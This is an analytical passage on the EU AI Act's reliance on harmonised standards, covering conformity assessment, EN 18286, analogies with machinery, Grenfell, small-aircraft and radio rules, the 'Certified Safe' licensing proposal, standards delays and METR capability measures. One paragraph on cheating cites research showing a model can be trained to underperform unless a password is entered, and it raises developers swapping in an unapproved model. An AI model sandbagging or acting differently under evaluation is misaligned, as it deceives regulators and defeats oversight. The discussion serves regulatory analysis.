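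The fallback answers one objection to the two-tier design, that a standards body could delay the law by failing to deliver standards. But the Commission would still need experts to write the detail, and many of them sit on the committee that has just failed to deliver. The European Union postponed the high-risk duties in 2026 partly because standards and common specifications were both late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

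### Who checks the system before sale

Conformity assessment is how a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the requirements. Article 43 sets out different routes for different systems, and harmonised standards affect some of these routes.

| High-risk system | Route | Effect of following harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | Internal control or a notified body | The provider may choose internal control only if it applies the standards in full |
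| Other uses in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit | Internal control | None on the route |
| AI safety components in products such as medical devices | The procedure in that product's own law | May allow the maker to avoid a notified body, if the product law permits this |

Under internal control, the provider checks its quality management system against Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the essential requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration. Nobody outside the company takes part, so the hiring software can reach the market without certification in the strict sense.

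A notified body assesses the quality management system, examines the technical documentation and issues a certificate if it is satisfied. It can demand further tests or carry them out itself, and it audits the provider periodically afterwards. If other means of verification are not enough, it can ask for access to the trained model.

For biometric systems, technical standards help determine whether an outsider must assess the system. A company that sells face recognition to stadium owners, for example, may assess itself if cited standards or common specifications cover all the essential requirements and it applies them in full. It needs a notified body if no such standards or specifications exist, or if it applies them only in part. Where the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the company needs the notified body only for the restricted part. If a system for the police or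 for immigration or asylum authorities needs an outside assessment, a public authority carries it out.

Following EN 18286 is not enough to let the stadium supplier assess its own system, because the standard covers how the company organises its work and leaves out most of the essential requirements for the system. The supplier will need a notified body until the Commission cites standards on matters such as risk management, data and accuracy, or adopts common specifications. If those documents are still missing in December 2027, every provider in the same position will need a notified body at the same time.

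Supporters can defend letting providers who follow a standard avoid outside assessment by arguing that an assessor's judgement adds less once experts have agreed on a method. That argument is persuasive if the standard contains measurements that an authority could repeat later, but much less so if it requires the provider to choose and justify a threshold, as the JRC expects for some accuracy requirements. A provider could then follow the standard fully, choose a lenient threshold and face no outside assessor before sale. The authorities could still intervene afterwards, but only if they noticed the lenient threshold.

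The route for products is more complicated because both the AI Act and a product law apply. An AI component in a medical device counts as high-risk if it has a safety function and the device requires third-party assessment. The European Union clarified in 2026 that high-risk status does not automatically mean a notified body must assess the product. Manufacturers can still choose a procedure based on harmonised standards if the product law allows it, but under Article 43 they must also have applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's essential requirements.

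Under certain conditions, notified bodies that already assess such products may also assess the AI in them from 27 July 2026 until January 2028. The duties for AI in products begin about six months later. To continue after January 2028, these bodies need a designation under the AI Act, which they can apply for at any time.

Machinery now has separate rules. The Commission must write the AI requirements into the machinery regulation, and until it cites AI standards under that regulation, manufacturers can rely on the standards it has cited under the AI Act. The Commission is also responsible for any third-party assessment required for AI systems that its AI Office supervises, which include many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For example, the Commission could be the assessor for a face recognition product that a frontier developer built on its own model.

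Article 43 applies to high-risk systems, not to the underlying model. It requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count. This works well if the provider can foresee what retraining will do to its system, but a provider that cannot predict which abilities will appear has little to write in the plan.

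### Article 17 and EN 18286, clause by clause

Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, and lists what the system must include. The enquiry draft of October 2025 shows how the standards committee turned that list into clauses. The committee may have changed some details before the final vote.

| Duty in Article 17(1) | Clause in the draft | What the draft adds |
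|---|---|---|
| (a) Strategy for regulatory compliance | 4.4, 9.3 | The provider must plan how it will meet each group of legal duties and handle changes to its systems |
| (e) Technical specifications to apply | 4.4 | The provider must record which method it uses for each essential requirement and justify any that lack a presumption |
| (g) Risk management | 8.1 | The presumption depends on a risk management system that complies with Article 9 |
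| (k) Record-keeping | 4.5, 8.7 | The provider must control versions, protect documents and write its quality management documentation for auditors |
| (l) Resources | 7.1, 9.2 | The provider must consider staff, knowledge, infrastructure, security of supply and time |
| (m) Accountability | 5.3 | Top management must assign named responsibilities |

The accountability duty shows the method at its best. Article 17 requires a framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff, which a company could satisfy with an organisation chart. The draft standard goes further by requiring top management to assign responsibility for making the quality management system conform to the standard and for reporting on how the system performs. The company must also make a specific role responsible for overseeing risk management and approving risk controls. It may outsource the work but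 remains responsible for it. An auditor at the hiring company could ask who approved the latest controls and then look for the record.

The standard helps least with risk management. Clause 8.1 makes it part of the company's procedures, but the presumption holds only if the risk management system complies with Article 9. The committee is writing a separate standard, prEN 18228, to fill in the detail Article 9 leaves open. Until the Commission cites that standard, the hiring company can gain a presumption for most of its quality management system but must still prove that its way of judging discrimination risks is adequate.

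Some of the draft's most protective suggestions are also optional. An annex describes how a company should consult people whose rights its system may affect, starting before design begins. But the annex is informative, so a provider can skip it and still comply with the standard. A confidential channel for staff to report concerns is optional too, because the draft says that a provider "can" set one up.

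CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says the standard gives consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI, and addresses human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. It does so only indirectly, because the draft requires companies to have procedures for these matters but its annex claims no presumption of conformity with the articles that govern them. A company could run an excellent quality management system and still sell software that ranks women below equally qualified men, though its procedures would make it more likely to find and correct the fault. No authority has yet had to rely on the standard, because Article 17 does not apply until December 2027.

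The legal basis of the presumption is also less clear than the annex suggests. In the 2024 text, Article 40 gives high-risk systems a presumption for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, but Article 17 is in the next section, among the obligations of providers. The enquiry draft has the same mismatch, since it defines the essential requirements as those in the earlier section, but its annex lists Article 17 among them.

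The 2026 regulation supports the wider reading. One of its recitals, on companies with duties under both sections, refers to cited standards that give a presumption for the Act's "requirements or obligations". Arthur Cox also reads the citation as giving a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The wider reading is therefore more likely, but a recital does not create a presumption by itself. In court, the provider would have to rely on the operative articles and the Commission's decision.

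Small companies may not need to apply everything in the standard. The Act originally let microenterprises meet the quality management duty in a simplified way, and the 2026 regulation extends this to all small and medium-sized enterprises. A frontier developer would not normally qualify. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, a catalogue entry on the final standard, says the standard is mainly for organisations in any sector that supply high-risk systems. A frontier developer could still adopt its procedures, but doing so would give it no presumption of conformity for its general-purpose models.

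### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not a substitute

Many companies had an AI management system before EN 18286 existed. The usual model is ISO/IEC 42001:2023, an international standard against which private bodies issue certificates. The two standards have much in common. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 has a table pairing most of its main headings with those of ISO/IEC 42001, and its wording on how to document failures comes directly from that standard.

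The European Commission requested a standard separate from ISO/IEC 42001 because the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires. The resulting draft, EN 18286, defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements and bases a company's quality policy and objectives on that definition. It also includes a clause on a strategy for regulatory compliance, which ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. A company could therefore follow ISO/IEC 42001 carefully and still have no plan for showing that a product meets Articles 9 to 15 of the Act.

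The Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 under the AI Act, so a certificate gives no presumption of conformity, though it can still serve as evidence. The hiring company might use its existing records to show that staff are competent or that it reviews its procedures regularly, and then add whatever else Article 17 requires.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that an outside body has examined the company, but it carries no special weight under the Act. A provider that follows EN 18286 gets the legal advantage, even though for most of the uses in Annex III nobody else has to check that it has followed the standard.

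## How the division has worked for machines, buildings, aircraft and radio equipment

Laws on machinery, buildings, small aeroplanes and radio equipment all set a safety goal and leave most of the detail to another document. They differ in who writes that document and in what a company gains by following it.

| Product | Goal in law | Document with the detail | What a company gains by following it |
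|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery (EU) | People can operate, adjust and maintain the machine without risk | Harmonised standards | A presumption of conformity |
| External walls (England, before the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire) | The walls adequately resist the spread of fire | Government guidance that relies on British test standards | Evidence in its favour if someone alleges a breach |
| Small aeroplanes (US) | The design achieves a stated safety result | Industry standards that the regulator has accepted | A method it does not have to devise or defend itself |
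| Internet-connected radio equipment (EU) | The device does not harm networks, protects personal data and guards against fraud | Harmonised standards, cited with restrictions | A presumption of conformity and the right to assess itself, except where a restriction applies |

### Machinery

Engineers have known for generations how machines crush, cut and trap people. Many of the measurements they need are of the human body, which doesn't change when a maker redesigns its product. The standard EN ISO 13857, for instance, requires a guard with openings between 12 and 20 mm wide to stand at least 120 mm from the moving part.

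Standards for machines can still fall short of the law. In 2015 the Commission cited a standard for earth-moving machines but withheld the presumption of conformity from its clause on what the driver can see. The clause did not ensure the visibility that the law requires, so drivers could run over people they could not see. The rest of the standard kept its legal effect.

Under the Machinery Directive, most makers assess their own machines. Makers of certain saws, presses and other dangerous machines can do so only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant risks. It is hard to say how many injuries the system has prevented, because automation, training and the decline of factory work also affect accident rates.

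After decades of relying on standards for machines, legislators kept the same structure when they replaced the directive with a regulation in 2023. But they did not rely on standards alone for safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Makers of these components must use a notified body even if they follow harmonised standards in full.

### External walls and the Grenfell Tower fire

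On 14 June 2017 a fire spread from one flat over the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. Specification Online's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry publishes damning Phase 2 report* (2024) calls it the UK's worst residential fire since the Second World War. During a recent refurbishment, contractors had covered the building with panels of thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily.

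The rules on fire safety in buildings had all the parts of a two-tier design. The Building Regulations required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", taking account of the building's height, use and position. The government's guidance, Approved Document B, described ways to meet this requirement. Following the guidance did not guarantee compliance, but builders accused of a breach could cite this in their defence.

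For tall buildings, the guidance offered two main routes. A builder could have the whole wall system tested on a rig several metres high, with a fire at the bottom. Or it could choose the materials separately, provided the outer surface had a rating called Class 0 and the insulation was of limited combustibility. A material could obtain Class 0 through small-scale tests of how its surface reacts to flame and heat. In these tests, an aluminium skin can shield the plastic behind it, but in a large fire the skin deforms or melts and the plastic burns.

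The public inquiry into the fire concluded in its first report, in October 2019, that the walls had not met the legal requirement. Applying that general requirement directly would therefore have ruled out the walls, but nobody had done so. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, found that people in the construction industry had come to treat the guidance as if it were the law. It recommended that the guidance carry a warning that following it does not necessarily mean complying with the regulations.

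The guidance was defective, and the government had evidence of this 16 years before the fire. In 2001 it commissioned a large-scale test in which panels with a polyethylene core burned violently. It did not publish the result and left Class 0 in the guidance. In 2013, after an earlier fire in a London tower block killed six people, a coroner asked for a review of the guidance. The government had not finished that review by 2017.

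Manufacturers also corrupted the evidence, according to the Inquiry. Arconic, which made the panels, had test results showing that they performed much worse when folded into the shape used on the tower. It did not give them to the body that certified the product, and the certificate misled readers about the panels' fire performance. Arconic denies concealing information. The more realistic full-scale test was also unreliable, because Celotex, which made most of the insulation and paid for the test, added fire-resistant boards to the rig and did not disclose them when it marketed the product.

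The certification body needed fees from manufacturers and did not examine their claims rigorously enough. The architect, the contractors and the local authority's building inspectors could each have stopped the project, but none checked the wall properly, and several assumed that someone else had.

The UK government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report government response* accepts all the findings, including those against the government. The Inquiry addressed 37 of its 58 recommendations to the government.

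### Small aeroplanes

The American rules for small aeroplanes, known as Part 23, used to prescribe how to design them. In 2013 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to reorganise the rules to make safety improvements easier to approve. The Federal Register's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) replaced the design prescriptions with performance goals. Flight Safety Foundation (2017) reported that the new rules took effect in late August 2017 for aeroplanes weighing up to 19,000 pounds with no more than 19 passenger seats.

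A manufacturer must now show how its design meets each goal by using a "means of compliance", a detailed design standard that achieves the rule's safety intent. It can propose its own or use an industry standard that the FAA has accepted. Many of these standards come from a committee of ASTM International, a standards organisation. The FAA works with industry on that committee (Federal Register, 2025).

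*Aircraft certification reform continues to advance*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), gives the example of an aeroplane that runs on batteries and fuel cells. ASTM could publish a standard for such a propulsion system and send it to the FAA. If the FAA accepted it as a way to meet the goal for fuel systems, any manufacturer could use it. Under the old method, engineers might have had to apply a rule written for fuel tanks and pumps to a battery.

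Even when an aircraft manufacturer follows an accepted standard, the FAA reviews the design and decides whether to certify it. In the EU, some manufacturers that follow harmonised standards do not need outside assessment.

FAA officials found the change difficult to apply. GAO's *Aviation Certification* (2020), a review by Congress's audit office, found delays in accepting ASTM standards and in judging methods that manufacturers had devised. FAA staff did not know how much detail to demand. The ASTM standards did not always correspond one to one with the goals, so it could be unclear which part of a standard was supposed to satisfy which goal. The office in charge of the change could not identify all the projects under the new rules.

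The FAA took years to fix these problems. In March 2022 it published a table linking each goal to the relevant ASTM standards, and a guide for reviewers followed in June. In April 2026, more than eight years after the rules took effect, the FAA showed GAO the instructions it had given staff for recording and resolving concerns about a design.

There is little evidence on the effects. In March 2025 the FAA told GAO that so few aeroplanes certified under the new rules were in service that it would probably take quite some time to analyse safety trends. It also reported that approval times had fallen and that it had issued no special conditions or exemptions under the new rules. The FAA uses these when a prescriptive rule does not fit an unusual design.

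The lack of special conditions is weaker evidence than it seems, because few unusual designs would fail to fit a performance goal. The FAA now makes the difficult judgements when it reviews the means of compliance, a task its staff had struggled with. Shorter approval times are more encouraging, but they may partly reflect growing experience with the process. The case shows that a regulator can replace prescriptive rules with goals and still certify aeroplanes, but it does not yet show that the aeroplanes are safer.

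### Radio equipment

The EU's cybersecurity requirements for radio equipment apply to many devices that connect to the internet, from toys to payment terminals. BSI's *Radio equipment directive cybersecurity testing for radio products* lists three goals. A device must not harm the network or misuse its resources, must protect personal data and privacy, and must have features that guard against fraud. The requirements took effect on 1 August 2025.

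The detail is in three standards, EN 18031-1, -2 and -3. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) cited them on 28 January 2025, six months before the requirements applied. But the Commission had found places where a maker could follow the text and still miss the legal goal. It attached four restrictions, which it explains in its *Guidance on the Application of the Harmonised Standards Series EN 18031:2024*:

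- The sections headed "rationale" and "guidance" give no presumption of conformity, because they contain no specifications.
- A device gets no presumption if its maker uses an option in the standards that lets the user go without a password.
- Toys and childcare devices get no presumption if their access controls do not ensure that a parent or guardian is in charge. Some of the methods in the standard might be incompatible with parental control.
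- For devices that handle money, the criteria for secure software updates give no presumption at all. The standard lists methods such as digital signatures and access controls, but none of them is sufficient alone.

The restrictions affect makers differently. A company that sells a baby monitor can assess its own product if it requires a password and ensures parental control. A company whose payment terminal falls under the clause on updates must have it assessed by a notified body, however good its design is. When the European Commission wrote the guidance, 24 notified bodies were competent to do this work.

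The Commission noticed these faults before the requirements applied, and it could correct them without rewriting the standards or delaying the rest. However, a careful reader could find these faults on paper, since anyone who knows about security can see that a blank password protects nothing. The weakness of Class 0 was harder to see in the guidance, and officials needed a large fire test to demonstrate it. The radio case is also too recent to show whether devices have become more secure.

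### Aircraft certification as a model for frontier AI

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI in the United States, adapts the FAA's process for certifying new types of aircraft. A new federal agency would have to approve each large model before its developer trained it and again before deployment. The approval would be both a licence and a certificate.

The process would apply to models that a developer plans to train with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer would first submit its design, its training timeline and its plans for safety and security. It would also predict how capable the model would be at several checkpoints during training, with a margin of error for each prediction. The agency could refuse permission to train if it found the predictions unreasonable.

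The developer would test the model at each checkpoint and report the results. A model that turned out more capable than predicted might need tighter security, and in an extreme case the agency could stop the training. For example, if a model already matched the best in the world a third of the way through training and was still improving quickly, the agency could pause the run until it knew what safeguards the finished model would need.

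While training continued, the agency and the developer would draw up a "certification basis", the list of requirements the finished model must meet. The developer would also write a plan for experiments to show that the model met them. In aviation, these requirements can be very exact. For example, emergency lights on a large airliner must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Aviation regulators add special conditions for unusual features, and the Airbus A380 needed 32 such conditions. An AI model that could browse the internet on its own might need a special condition requiring it to follow websites' instructions to automated visitors.

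After training, the developer would run the experiments and submit the results. The agency would have full access to the model and would repeat a sample of the tests, ideally without revealing in advance which ones. If satisfied, it would issue a document stating where and how the developer could deploy the model. Inspections, incident reports and further tests would continue afterwards.

*Certified Safe* takes its examples of exact requirements from the rules for large airliners. In Part 23, its rules for small aeroplanes, the FAA has replaced such requirements with goals. *Certified Safe* would allow early requirements for AI to be closer to principles and to become more specific with experience. In that form, the proposal resembles Part 23 and the approach that Schuett and colleagues recommend. But the agency and the developer would negotiate the detail for each model, whereas under Part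 23 a manufacturer can use a standard that the FAA has already accepted.

*Certified Safe* argues that the FAA's process works, citing a record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with over ten million flights a year. That record also owes much to pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control. The count excludes the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019 in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. *Certified Safe* itself describes how Boeing obtained an exemption from one requirement in 2014 and hid what it knew about unsafe systems. In January 2025 a collision near Washington killed another 67 people, although that accident involved air traffic, not the certification of a design.

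*Certified Safe* lists 13 difficulties and rates five of them "deep", meaning that approval cannot succeed without much more work on them:

1. A developer might deploy a model without approval, for instance inside the company, or swap the approved model for another.
2. Nobody knows how to write a list of requirements that together make a model safe enough to deploy.
3. Developers and regulators lack reliable experiments to show that a model meets each requirement.
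4. A threshold based on computing power becomes outdated as training gets cheaper.
5. Delays and costs could weaken the American lead in AI.

The missing list of requirements is the most serious of these, because the rest of the process depends on having that list. Aviation regulators can list the ways an aeroplane might crash because they have investigated crashes for decades. The list for airliners even covers pilots who pass out, so flight attendants must have an emergency way into the cockpit. A regulator could try to list the ways a model might cause harm, but would have few past disasters to learn from. Some harms might also arise only when several minor failures coincide, and testing each item on the list separately could miss them.

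Cheating is one of the difficulties that *Certified Safe* considers too uncertain to rate. Volkswagen sold 11 million cars with software that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. Researchers have shown that a developer could similarly train a model to act less capable than it is unless the user enters a password. Full access to the model would help the agency, but the agency would still need to know that the model it examined was the one the developer later deployed.

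*Certified Safe* cites a projection that the cost of training a model as capable as one at the computing-power threshold in 2024 will fall from over $150 million that year to $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. If the agency keeps the threshold where it is, some dangerous models will need too little computing power to be covered, but if it lowers the threshold, it may have to examine far more models than it can handle. The proposal suggests several tiers of scrutiny, but someone would still have to decide which models belong in each tier.

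Requiring approval before training is the strongest part of the proposal. An agency could then demand safeguards against harm that occurs before release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. It could also start requiring this approval before the full list of deployment requirements was written.

### Conditions for success

Four cases are too few to prove what makes the two-tier design work, especially as only machinery has a long record under it. But Grenfell shows that understanding the hazard is not enough. Officials knew by 2001 that these panels could burn violently, and the system still let builders put them on the tower. People understand the hazards of frontier AI less well than those of cladding.

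Above all, the English building system lacked an outside body with power over the technical detail. For radio equipment, standards bodies wrote the documents and the Commission decided how far to give them legal effect. The FAA likewise decides whether to accept an ASTM standard, even though its own staff take part in the drafting. In England the government wrote the guidance, and builders could rely on it without any other body having approved it. The government also received the evidence against the guidance and decided whether to publish that evidence.

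The Commission checks harmonised standards before citing them, which formally meets this condition for high-risk AI systems, but no such standards exist for frontier models. The reviewer also needs enough expertise to find the faults. The Commission could find the blank password by reading the standard. To discover that a test underestimates a model's hacking ability, it would probably need access to the model and staff who could draw out more of that ability than the developer did.

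The test must also reflect how the product causes harm. A hand can fit through a gap in a machine guard, so measuring the gap checks the danger directly. Class 0 tested the surface of a panel, but the danger was in its core. The guidance let builders use Class 0 even though a better test was available. Whether tests of frontier models measure the right thing is still in dispute. Until that is settled, a standard that lets developers choose among several tests could repeat the mistake.

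Evidence of danger has to reach the people who can change the document or withdraw a product. Aircraft crashes and machine injuries are usually visible, and officials investigate them. At Grenfell, the crucial test results were in government and manufacturers' files. Frontier AI fails this condition to the extent that developers control what outsiders learn about their tests. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring incident reports and protecting employees who warn the regulator, and notes that a Volkswagen employee who defied his supervisors exposed the cheating software. Lawmakers could adopt both measures without waiting for better technical standards.

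The condition frontier AI comes closest to meeting is that one party is responsible for the finished product. The maker of a machine, aeroplane or radio device is responsible for all of it, whereas at Grenfell the client, architect, contractors, suppliers and inspectors could each blame the others. A frontier developer designs and trains the model and usually runs it too. Responsibility is less clear when another company builds a product on the model, or when the developer publishes the model for anyone to modify. Once the model is published, the developer can no longer correct or withdraw other people's copies.

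## Whether standards can be revised as fast as AI capabilities change

The second premise of the case for a two-tier design is that experts can write and revise the technical detail in time for it to be useful. Nobody has yet revised a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so the evidence so far concerns how long the first versions took and how much AI models changed in the meantime.

### How long the AI Act standards have taken

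The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on 22 May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024 the two organisations reported significant delays, and they missed the deadline. The Commission's replacement request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), gave them ten weeks, until 31 August 2025. They missed that date too, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the Act's timeline. In September 2025 a presentation to national officials, the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), projected the first standards for the second half of 2026.

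In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on emergency measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active in the JTC 21 committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft won approval at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual formal vote. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

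EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to be finished, and national bodies still held a formal vote on it. The working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce. The enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it three months later.

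That makes almost 41 months from the first request to the citation. The experts spent nearly 29 of those months agreeing on a draft. For the first year, though, legislators were still negotiating the Act, so the experts were writing detail for a law whose text could change.

The other standards have taken longer. The table compares the plans ETUC reported in December 2025 with the standards' status in July 2026, as listed in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

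| Subject | Plan in December 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Enquiry to close on 22 January 2026 | Published |
| Risk management | Finished draft by mid-December | In development |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry from 23 January 2026 | In development, now as three documents |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry from 11 February 2026, as part of the same series | No longer listed in that series |
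| Cybersecurity | New draft before Christmas | In development |
| Datasets and bias | Working drafts by early 2026 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | Enquiry by February 2026 | In development |

The standards still in development in July remained unfinished in October 2026, according to the European Parliament. The Commission's second request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to renew it again.

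Explanations for the delay differ. Commission officials told the committee that it was largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. The presentation to national officials cited the subject's novelty, the time needed for consensus, and the many new members who had never drafted a standard.

Some of these causes should matter less next time, because the new members will have learned how to draft and a revision starts from an existing text. But consensus will take time again, and new models can raise subjects that have no settled practice. Revisions can be slow even in fields that change far less than AI. The revision of the European cement standard has been under way for more than a decade, according to adamleonsmith.

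The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, so work on standards for frontier models had not begun. If it made a request in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, CEN and CENELEC would adopt the first standard in about March 2030.

### How the law came to wait for its standards

The Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start them only once standards and other support were available. Legislators instead set fixed dates in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which delayed the duties by 16 months for Annex III uses, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for products, to 2 August 2028. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first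 duties would have begun.

The European Union cited delays in standards, common specifications and guidance, and the slowness of member states in setting up supervisory authorities. Legislators concluded that keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs without justification.

In principle, the two-tier design lets the law apply before standards exist, because a provider can justify its own method. Legislators could therefore have started the duties on time. Their decision to wait suggests that they did not trust the goals in Articles 9 to 15 to work without standards, at least not at a cost they would accept. This evidence is not conclusive, because supervisory authorities were also missing, and a law that nobody supervises would have been a problem even with perfect standards.

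Job applicants whom hiring software rejects in 2027 have less legal protection. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but for most of that year the company has no duty under the Act to manage the software's risks or test its accuracy.

Fixed dates were better than the Commission's original idea of starting the duties only when the standards were ready, which would have given the companies whose experts sit on the committee a reason to work slowly. But legislators have moved the dates once because standards were late, and a company might reasonably bet that they will do so again.

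### How far the models moved in the same period

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes a measure called the 50% time horizon. METR gives a model tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model with a horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person an hour.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. This is a roughly 270-fold increase in 38 months, about as long as CEN and CENELEC took to get from the first request to the adoption of EN 18286.

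The two figures are not strictly comparable, because METR corrected its method in March 2026, after it had published the GPT-4 figure, and the correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview is also a lower bound, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Even with an error of 20%, the rise would be more than 200-fold.

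In METR's January data, the horizon doubled every 89 days from 2024 onward. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of about four months, using a stricter version of the measure that requires 80% success. Newer values do not show how fast the horizon is growing now. METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but does not regard them as robust.

Task length matters to standards because a test made of five-minute tasks cannot show what a model will do when someone leaves it to work for a day, so a new test is needed. But task length does not measure risk. A model might answer a short question with instructions for making a poison, and another might spend two days tidying a spreadsheet. Models also fail half of their attempts at tasks as long as their time horizon, and long tasks are hard to score.

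METR introduced its current set of tasks in January 2026, and by May the best model had reached the limit of what they could measure. METR can replace its tasks on its own, whereas revising a standard can require the agreement of national bodies from more than 20 countries.

### Which parts of a standard age quickly

Supporters of standards can reply that a new model does not make every part of a standard obsolete. For example, a rule that a named manager must approve risk controls still makes sense for Claude Mythos Preview, as it did for GPT-4. To test this reply, the table sorts the content of standards into four groups and gives rough estimates of each group's lifespan for frontier models.

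| Content | Example | What would force a revision | Likely life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management processes | A named manager approves the risk controls | A change in how developers work, such as heavy use of models before release | Five years or more |
| Risk categories | A list that includes discrimination, data poisoning and cyberattacks | A new kind of ability or use | Two or three years |
| Test protocols | A set of hacking tasks, with rules on the tools a model may use | Models that solve nearly every task, or better ways of drawing out their abilities | Less than a year |
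| Numerical thresholds | A pass mark on those tasks, or a limit on computing power used in training | A new model generation or cheaper training | Months |

The estimate for risk categories draws on the history of ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terms and concepts. The international committee published it in 2022, shortly before chatbots made generative AI widely known. Its amendment on generative AI was approved, with comments, only in late 2025. According to ETUC, the committee was by then already planning another amendment on agents. The original definitions remained usable, but for three years the standard had no terms for the most widely discussed kind of AI.

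Some numbers go out of date more slowly. A 90% pass mark on a hacking test becomes meaningless when every new model scores 99%, but the $500 million threshold in SB 1047's definition of critical harms stays meaningful as models improve, because it describes the harm rather than the technology.

The order of the committee's work fits the reply. It finished the standard on management processes first, and those on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, where tests matter most, remain unfinished. For cybersecurity, the European Commission had asked for objectively verifiable criteria and, where applicable, test methods. ETUC reported that the Commission reviewed the working draft in late 2025 and found so many shortcomings that the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite.

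Faster committees would not remove all of the delay, because under the request they must reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The Commission defines this as consolidated findings that people in the field accept as good practice, which are not necessarily the latest research. That is sensible for a machine guard, because a factory should not rely on an experimental one, but many of the most informative tests for frontier models are still experimental. By the time experts accept a test as good practice, it may no longer be informative for the newest models.

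Much of the text in a standard can stay current as AI capabilities change. Requirements for a management process, for example, can last five years, but a certifier can't use them to determine whether a particular model can hack into a bank. For that, the certifier needs tests and pass marks, which go out of date fastest. A committee can keep its standard up to date by leaving these out and asking developers to choose and justify their own, but the standard then specifies less of what the certifier needs.

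### How long a certificate lasts

A certificate can become outdated even if the standard behind it does not change. Under Article 44 of the AI Act, a notified body's certificate is valid for at most four years for the uses in Annex III and five years for AI in regulated products. The body can renew it for further periods under the same limits after a reassessment. It must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate earlier if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not correct the fault in time.

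The EU AI Act's four-year limit on certificates is longer than the time between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview. The limit also does not affect a company that assesses its own hiring software, because the company receives no certificate to renew. Nor does the Act require certificates for general-purpose models. Copying the Act's validity periods in a future scheme for frontier models would be unwise.

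Between renewals, the main safeguard is the rule that a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Suppose the company selling face recognition to stadiums gets a certificate in January 2028 and retrains its system every month. By January 2032 it will have made 48 updates. For each one, someone has to work out whether the company planned the change at the first assessment and, if not, whether the change affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

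The company must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance. The body then decides whether to do a new assessment or add a supplement to the certificate. The hiring company has no notified body, so it decides for itself whether its update is substantial, and a new assessment would cost it money.

A good plan can make monthly updates manageable. The stadium supplier might state in advance that it will retrain on new images, keep the system's purpose the same, and withdraw any version whose error rate exceeds a set limit for any age group. An assessor can judge those limits once and then check the records, but the plan can cover only the changes the supplier foresees.

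*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with the example of a system that sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak of a respiratory disease, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions. Hospital engineers make further changes. The provider insists that it is still the same system because its accuracy has not fallen, but many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

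Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only if three things stay constant: its function, the commitments that define when it works properly, and how well it meets them. On this view, the new fairness constraints and explanations would make the triage system a new one, whatever its accuracy, unless the provider had planned for them.

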